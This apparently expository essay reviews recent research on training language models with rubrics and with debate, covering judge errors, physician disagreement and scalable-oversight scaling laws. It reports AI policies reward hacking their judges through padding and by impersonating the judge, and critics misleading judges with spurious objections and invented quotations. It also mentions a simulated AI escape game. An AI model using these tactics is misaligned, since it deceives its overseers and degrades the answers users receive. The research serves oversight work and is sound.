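All seven judges tested were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human criteria than with their own. GPT-4o-mini with human criteria did better than any of the stronger models with their own. The models were evidently much better at applying good criteria than at thinking of them. Rubrics generated by five different methods covered 26% to 54% of what the human rubrics required, and more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human ones.

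In one case, a user wanted a program that would convert every query from one database language to another. The human rubric required the answer to state that this was unrealistic and specify which queries it would handle. A model's rubric required particular programming tools, and the judge using it preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. Writing the human criterion took less skill than writing the converter, because the annotator only had to notice that the request was unrealistic.

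The size of the human advantage is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They favoured cases where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is probably why some judges without criteria did worse than chance. Most of the models also date from late 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may write better criteria.

These results are encouraging for rubric authors as long as they still notice things that models miss. The results don't show what happens when a model notices more than the author does and the human rubric is the one missing criteria.

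### Where physicians disagree

Disagreement among experts limits what anyone can learn from their verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree on those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of verdicts that a criterion was met. Physicians disagreed in only 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below half, a group that mixes bad answers with borderline ones. Part of the pattern is automatic because the same verdicts determine both quality and disagreement. When two physicians disagree, for example, exactly half of their verdicts are favourable. After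 a correction for this, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

If the pattern holds, training on physicians' judgments should become harder as a policy improves. At first, the judge can reward clearly good answers over clearly bad ones. Once the policy rarely writes bad answers, more of the useful comparisons will be between answers of similar quality, where physicians are least reliable. Even a judge that imitated physicians perfectly would have this problem.

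More precise criteria might not help much. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement among physicians, and wording that called for a value judgment made little difference. Physicians' general leniency or severity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, including how each physician reacted to it and any inconsistency in that physician's own judgment.

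Missing information had a clearer effect. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Where medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed in 13.4%, about the same as with no uncertainty. A rubric author can reduce disagreement caused by missing information by supplying the details, such as how much paracetamol the patient plans to take and for how long. But missing information also explained only about 3% of the variation.

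The figure for unsettled medical questions may be low because physicians agreed that a good response should admit the uncertainty, not because they knew the answers. A criterion can reward that admission without helping a policy resolve the question. The data also cannot show whether more physicians would have settled the close cases. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties, and no physician graded the same case twice.

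## Whether higher rubric scores still mean better answers

Judges make mistakes, and training gives a policy thousands of chances to learn to exploit them. The result is reward hacking, in which the training score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. If rubric scores stop tracking quality while a policy is still weaker than the rubric's authors, the scores can hardly help the policy surpass those authors.

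Rubric training can fail in this way through the judge or through the rubric itself. Suppose answer E to the patient on warfarin gives the same advice as answer A and tells her to "watch out for any problems". The physician's third criterion requires the answer to list signs of bleeding that call for urgent care. E lists none, but a careless judge might credit it anyway and give E a full score, which a better judge would correct. Answer F meets all four criteria, but it continues for another page and states that St John's wort, a herbal remedy that weakens warfarin, is safe to take with it. No criterion covers that claim, so even a perfect judge would give F a full score.

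Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at the training-data company Scale AI, measured the two failures separately in a study from May 2026.

### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers trained it on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge's verdicts matched it on 92% in both fields.

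Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts in its field. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated how much of this new credit the panel rejected:

> exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
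|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved at first. Its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while its score from the weak judge kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate check, its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

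The fall in the HealthBench score is stronger and more direct evidence than the exploitation rate that the policy got worse. The exploitation rate can rise because real improvements have run out, even if false credits are no more common than before.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was merely on the right topic, like answer E. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately produced reward hacking by giving a judge known biases.

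Expert-written criteria do not prevent this failure. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with the doctors' own criteria, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. In both runs, the reward rose while three stronger judges applying the same criteria gave lower and lower scores. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and a criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the training judge gave it credit.

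To see how common such mistakes were, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some answers, but that is unlikely to explain most of the credit.

The reference panel in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues can also be wrong. The researchers compared models' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So a fairly small difference in agreement with experts accompanied a sevenfold difference in wrongly credited criteria. Training may magnify small weaknesses in a judge, or the panel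 and the strong judge may share errors that make the strong judge look better than it is. The researchers say they cannot rule out shared errors.

### Faults that no criterion covers

The second failure appeared even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy's answers from before and after training on 500 prompts. When the three panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

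| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, which helps to explain most of these changes. The judges were also instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. Some of their preference for the original policy therefore comes from the instructions, and judges who cared more about completeness might have chosen differently.

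The fall in factual correctness is more serious, but the policy did not necessarily become more careless with each claim. The rating depended on the number of errors, and longer answers have room for more. As the policy met more of the criteria that required some content, its answers contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), while the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The one false claim in answer F may still harm a patient who reads it, however many true claims the answer contains.

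Mahmoud and colleagues offer an explanation based on what the rubrics reward. A model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they required the judge to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding faults, such as false or invented statements, carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

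This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. The researchers did not train a policy on rubrics that gave more weight to faults to see whether the decline went away, and they ran each set-up only once.

The experiment provides limited evidence about expert rubrics for two reasons. First, language models wrote the training rubrics, which came from a collection called RubricHub. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get a certain elbow injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each, neither of which few physicians would write. Second, the trained models were far below expert level. The best medical model never earned a third of the available points on HealthBench.

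Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on conversations from HealthBench, where the doctors who wrote the rubrics put more weight on faults. The table leaves out ties, so its first column differs slightly from the percentages above.

| | Model-written rubrics (RubricHub) | Doctors' rubrics (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for including something | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Weight for avoiding faults | 8.6% | 22.5% |
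| Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy | 86% | 68% |
| Judges without it preferred the original policy | 82% | 57% |
| Change in factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Change in overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The decline was much milder on HealthBench, but the doctors' criteria cannot be the reason, because the policy had trained only on RubricHub and the judges who rated factual correctness and overall quality saw no criteria. The difference must come from the conversations, on which the trained policy's answers grew by only about two-thirds. Nobody has yet run the more useful test of training one policy on doctors' criteria and another on model-written criteria for the same prompts, then having doctors compare the answers without a rubric.

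Rezaei and colleagues provide some evidence about training on rubrics written by people who were not specialists. Annotators wrote rubrics for 1,500 everyday prompts, and training on them raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares answers, from 30.0% to 46.4%. AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%. So the policy gained mainly by writing longer answers, even though people had written the rubrics.

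### As the policy approaches its author's level

These experiments used small policies, so conclusions about what happens near expert level rely partly on argument. The limited evidence on size is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

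Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much. GPT-4o-mini overrated the larger models less. Late in training, its scores in medicine exceeded Claude's by 50 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 40 for the 8-billion-parameter one. In science, the gap was 48 points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger. But by Claude's scores, the larger models' answers still got worse after a peak. In science, the average score late in training was 16 to 22 points below the peak, with no clear trend by model size.

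Some of the problem will probably shrink as models learn more medicine. A policy with more medical knowledge can meet more criteria honestly and will make fewer false claims in longer answers. OpenAI's panel of physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant's answers more accurate than those of other physicians, so accuracy doesn't inevitably decline in strong models. But that comparison can't show what rubric training contributed.

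When a policy has nearly mastered a rubric and few real differences between its answers remain, the training formula lets the judge's mistakes determine more of what the policy learns. Suppose all 16 answers in a group score 0.857 because none lists the signs of bleeding. The policy learns nothing from the prompt, since the scores are equal. But if the judge wrongly credits one answer with listing the signs, that answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of 16. The criterion's weight makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. If seven of the other answers had scored only 0.286, the same mistake would have raised the answer's advantage from about 0.9 to 1.3.

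A theoretical result also suggests that errors matter most near the top. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a standard formula for an ideally trained policy:

> average quality after training = average of (true quality × e^(score ÷ β)) ÷ average of e^(score ÷ β)

Both averages run over the answers the policy would have given before training. The number β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point, so the policy changes a lot when β is small. If quality and scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, a β of 0.5 gives the top-scoring tenth of answers 21% of the weight and the lowest-scoring tenth 3.5%. A β of 0.1 gives them 63% and less than 0.01%.

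In the extreme case, the policy always gives the answer with the highest score. A rubric that ranks the worst fifth of answers in reverse order then does no harm, but one that reverses the best fifth leads the policy to give the worst answer in that fifth, which is better than only 80% of the others. The second kind of rubric misplaces answers like Answer D, which lost points for correctly advising against paracetamol.

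Zhang and colleagues also found that rubrics were less reliable for comparing better answers. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the prompts alone, and the researchers checked how often the rubrics favoured the answer that GPT-4.1 chose when it compared two answers directly. The rubrics matched its choice on 66.2% of pairs written by an early version of Qwen3-8B, but on only 40.3% of pairs written by the fully trained version. Ties counted as wrong, so 40.3% does not mean the rubrics did worse than chance. They may have given many of the better answers the same score.

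The two failures probably change differently as the policy improves. False credit depends on how good the judge is compared with the policy. It should get worse if the policy improves and the judge does not, as when Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the policy as the judge. With missing criteria, an expert can write criteria against padding and obvious errors, which a stronger policy will produce less often anyway. But she cannot write a criterion against a mistake she would make herself, and such mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining errors as the policy approaches her level.

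The failures would also become harder to detect. Mahmoud's team could measure them because it had a panel of three models much stronger than the policy. No such panel exists for a frontier model, so its answers could get worse in ways that neither its judge nor the experts who wrote its rubric would notice.

### Repairs without a stronger model

Researchers have proposed several repairs, and for frontier models it matters whether a repair depends on something stronger than the policy. The simplest is to stop training at the right time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in view:

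> self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as if it could see the criteria. In all four main runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training score was still rising at the end, so it did not show that the panel's score had peaked.

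This signal detects only the first failure, because the gap shows whether the policy has absorbed the rubric but not what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original policy.

Rubric Dropout also needs no stronger model during training. At each step, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and score all 16 answers on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. On average the method favours the same answers as the full rubric, but it adds noise, especially for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the scores below to the 8-billion-parameter policy on tests separate from the training prompts.

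| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not stop it. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a better policy than training past it with dropout. However, finding the peak requires a stronger judge or a signal like the self-internalization gap.

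Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, did worse than no repair (27.0% in medicine).

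Neither version of dropout helps with missing criteria. Answer F meets all four of the physician's criteria, so it gets a full score whichever ones the method leaves out.

### Stricter judging and better criteria

MetaRubric addresses both failures, but depends more on what the judge knows. In Fan and Yoon's method, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of these becomes the score for that criterion. Answer E would score 0 for content on the signs of bleeding. The judge also rates how well the evidence supports the answer as a whole, and this rating caps the total reward. Answer F would therefore lose points if the judge knew about St John's wort. A further factor reduces the reward for irrelevant or padded answers.

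MetaRubric also revises the rubric during training. A revision may clarify a criterion, for instance by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", but it may not add a requirement, so the rubric never requires more than its author intended.

On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest conversations, MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.6 with ordinary rubric training to 13.0, and Qwen3-8B's from 7.2 to 10.3. Much of this gain may be possible without MetaRubric's checks or revisions. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, among other changes, scored 13.3 and 9.7 without them. The revised wording also did little by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the final rubric, it scored 9.0, below the 10.6 from ordinary training. Each result comes from a single run.

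In these experiments, GPT-5.4-mini, which is stronger than the policies, did both the judging and the revising. Part of the reward also came from multiple-choice questions based on reference answers, so someone had to know the right answers. A judge no stronger than the policy might still be able to check for missing content, which takes careful reading more than medical knowledge, but it would be much less reliable at deciding whether a claim is true.

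Other repairs try to find the criteria that an author left out. Rezaei and colleagues compare the policy's answers during training and add criteria for the differences, which can catch tricks that nobody foresaw. They cite an example from earlier work, self-praise, where a policy writes that its advice is "the most relevant" and the judge gives it credit for the claim. On the everyday prompts, the added criteria raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.0% to between 30.4% and 31.5%, depending on which earlier version of the policy supplied the answers for comparison. A fixed list of general requirements, used for every prompt, reached 30.3%, so it gave much of the same protection against padding without new criteria.

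They instructed o3-mini, which was much stronger than the policy, to base each new criterion on the answers and not on its own knowledge. So in principle, a model no stronger than the policy could write the criteria. But it would have to decide which differences between the answers deserve a reward, and the limewater example showed how it could reward a false claim.

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) has a model write a poor answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate judge of quality confirms the fault, the model revises the rubric to catch it. This raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fairly small model, wrote the poor answers, confirmed the faults and revised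 the rubrics, so the method doesn't need a stronger model to attack the rubric. But it needs a model that can recognise the fault, and a policy that surpassed its supervisors could make mistakes that look correct to them.

The fix in *Chasing the Tail* depends most openly on stronger models. Because scoring errors among the best answers do the most harm, Zhang and colleagues improve a rubric by having GPT-4.1 compare two excellent answers and write criteria that distinguish them. The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, could rarely write such answers, so stronger models supplied them. The table gives the results in medicine, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of the fully trained Qwen3-8B.

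| Answers used to improve the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| One pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Better answers produced better rubrics, and the policy still declined, but it started to do so much later in training. For example, one difference between two excellent answers led to a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm a diagnosis. However, the instructions for writing the initial rubrics ruled out criteria such as "the response must be accurate" as too vague. This makes judging easier but excludes the kind of open criterion that could have caught F's false claim.

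The developer of a frontier model would have to get the excellent answers from the model itself, by letting it think for longer or make many attempts and then comparing the best results. But someone would first have to pick out the best results, and few people can do that when the model has surpassed its experts.

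## Rubrics compared with debate

Irving and colleagues designed debate for judges who cannot pick out the best answer unaided. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge weaker than either, and the winner gets the reward. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the judge can get help from a model as capable as the one being supervised without having to trust it.

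### How an argument can help a weak judge

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters state an answer to the question before arguing. The argument serves only to produce a training reward. Users of the finished model get its answer without a debate.

Each statement can narrow the dispute to something easier to check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to a large limit, say a trillion. The first debater states the total and how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater identifies which half. The first debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

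A theorem in the same paper generalises this example. A judge that marks a finished answer with a manageable amount of computation can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With a debate, the same judge can supervise every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. By this analogy, rubric training belongs with the first case, because the judge marks each answer without hearing an objection.

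The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. Real models and people don't meet these assumptions, and Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy. They also ran a small experiment in which a program recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, though neither debater could falsify a pixel.

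### Objections made after reading the answer

A rubric's author has to foresee the faults in an answer, while a critic can read the answer and look for them. Answer F to the patient on warfarin got a full score under the physician's rubric despite falsely claiming that St John's wort is safe, an error that a critic could point out. Because the critic is a copy of the policy, it also becomes more knowledgeable whenever the policy does, whereas a rubric stays the same.

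In a debate, the model that wrote answer D, which lost points for advising against paracetamol, could also defend its answer. If a critic objected that the usual advice is to take paracetamol, the model could cite the newer research.

The judge would then have to decide who was right, which is harder in medicine than in arithmetic. The judge could settle the argument about primes by doing a calculation itself, but settling an argument about painkillers requires facts about patients. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to show the judge small parts of a document too long for it to read, and note that this works only if the debaters cannot fake what they show. A judge that could look up the trial might therefore accept D. But if nobody has recorded a drug interaction, neither debater can show the judge evidence of it.

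Irving and colleagues also worry that people may believe whatever fits their existing opinions. If the first debater states a falsehood the judge already believes, a correct reply may not change the judge's mind. When judging a debate, a physician who thinks paracetamol is the safer choice could reject D for the same reason her rubric penalised it.

### Training with and without a critic

Early attempts to train debaters often gave them information that the judge lacked. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used questions about a text hidden from the judge, so a debater could help simply by quoting the text. A team at Google DeepMind removed this advantage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave the judge everything the debaters could see and made it the less capable model. (RLAIF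 is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge provides the reward.)

The policy was a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The tasks resembled problems from a demanding American mathematics competition. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress in the debate runs. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

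For each problem, the policy wrote a solution, and a second copy of the policy read it and wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both roles.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
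| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers:

> (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This version of performance gap recovered is stricter than the original, which starts from the supervisor's own ability. Measured from the judge's 66.7%, debate recovered about three-quarters of the gap, but the judge alone recovered more than half. So the policy surpassed its judge even without a critic, presumably because checking these solutions was easier than finding them.

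The larger benefit appeared later in training. With the judge alone, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. This matters most when developers have no correct answers to check against, because they cannot tell when to stop training.

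This stability may partly reflect slower training, which would delay any instability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so each training step changed its solutions less. The two-point lead is also small and comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Only one run used correct answers.

However, in preliminary runs with a frozen critic, which did not learn during training, the policy did no better than with the judge alone. Per-item rubrics are also frozen, although they contain knowledge that a frozen critic may lack. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit flaws in that source, however intelligent it is, unless something in the training process prevents this.

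Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the solver to number its steps lowered peak accuracy. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking, and the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Comparing pairs had, however, helped Motwani and colleagues train a model to write better stories.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate has its own form of reward hacking. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The main runs therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept training stable, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

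Even the short critiques contained bold text, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. Instructions did not prevent this. One prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but the critic received more reward when the judge rejected them. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In a parallel mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solutions improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

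Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because users see only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. On this view, a solution that survives even unfair attacks is a good one. However, the solver may learn to write answers that look hard to attack but aren't the most accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to be useful when trained with the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but progress was slow when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Getting the judge to accept the right answer was a separate difficulty from identifying it.

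### When a judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines this difficulty more closely. It measures how accurately judges could label answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles as correct or incorrect, without training a policy. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the model that wrote an answer also argued for it. Debate added a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer.

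The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's labels, in points on a 100-point scale that counts correct and incorrect answers equally. For correct verdicts, the last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself rather than summarising what the debaters had written.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
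|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The first gain is the least certain, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

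Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that failed, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. This explanation is well supported but still a guess, because there were only five pairings.

The result also complicates the hope that checking stays easier than writing. In all five pairings, the debater was better at judging answers than at producing them, but that was not enough, because a judge can only gain from a critic that finds something the judge would have missed. A judge far less capable than the critic, however, may be unable to check what the critic has found. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same team that adds a mathematics task, describes this requirement as a minimum level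 of capability in the judge.

Where debate helped, further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of these cases. Kenton and colleagues also found that letting the solver reply didn't help their standard judge. A reply did help when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, a critique slowed the decline in reliability and a reply slowed it further, even though the critic had begun to invent quotations from the solution.

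So the experiments mostly support the use of a single critique, while the theoretical argument for debate depends on many rounds. The debaters counting primes needed about 40 exchanges to reach a claim that the judge could check. None of these experiments shows language models narrowing a dispute that way until a much weaker judge can settle it.

### People as judges

Unlike a small model that knows little medicine, a physician who is wrong about paracetamol has an opinion to give up. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct such opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Participants picked one of two statements about a development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants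 began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve when a single model argued for one statement. Debate can therefore correct some people's mistakes, which a rubric written by the same people would have preserved. But a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the participants remained unreliable supervisors. Combining several people's votes, weighted unequally, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

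Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a debate with each other, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

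### As the capability gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the supervised model pulls ahead. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to catch or resist the other. Besides debate, these were the party game Mafia, a search for malicious code hidden in a program, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer. They gave each model a rating in each role, using the formula from chess:

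> chance that the supervisor wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating) ÷ 400))

They then related these ratings to a general measure of capability, based on which model's answers users prefer. A gap of 400 points on that measure means users would choose the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimates below are for that gap and allow for a chain of supervisors, in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one.

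| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

All four estimates fall as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, so this result means the judge has learned almost nothing. Random guessing does not give a 50% success rate in the other games.

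More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that on a test of truthful answers, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges were harder to mislead. But they instructed their debaters rather than training them to win, and training made the critics in Google's experiment much more manipulative. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

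The four games did not include rubrics, so these estimates cannot rank them against debate. A closed criterion should stay more reliable as the policy improves, because finding a warning about bleeding in an answer does not become much harder when the policy knows more medicine. At worst, the policy stops learning anything from the criterion, whereas a debate judge that falls too far behind can start rewarding the wrong side.

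### Tasks without a correct answer

The comparison so far is unfair to both methods. The two mathematics experiments trained policies on problems whose answers researchers could check, while developers use rubrics mainly for tasks without checkable answers. Google's experiment kept correct answers out of the debate runs and trained a policy to surpass a weaker judge, which is close to the sandwiched test that expert rubrics still lack.

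Debate could do worse on open-ended tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when no objective answer exists. But their task was harder in one way, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. After finding a faulty step, it might still have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was right, whereas a judge of medical advice could mark an answer down for the fault alone.

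*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether debate works for research tasks that are hard to supervise. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try such tasks with small models and to use a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of correct answers.

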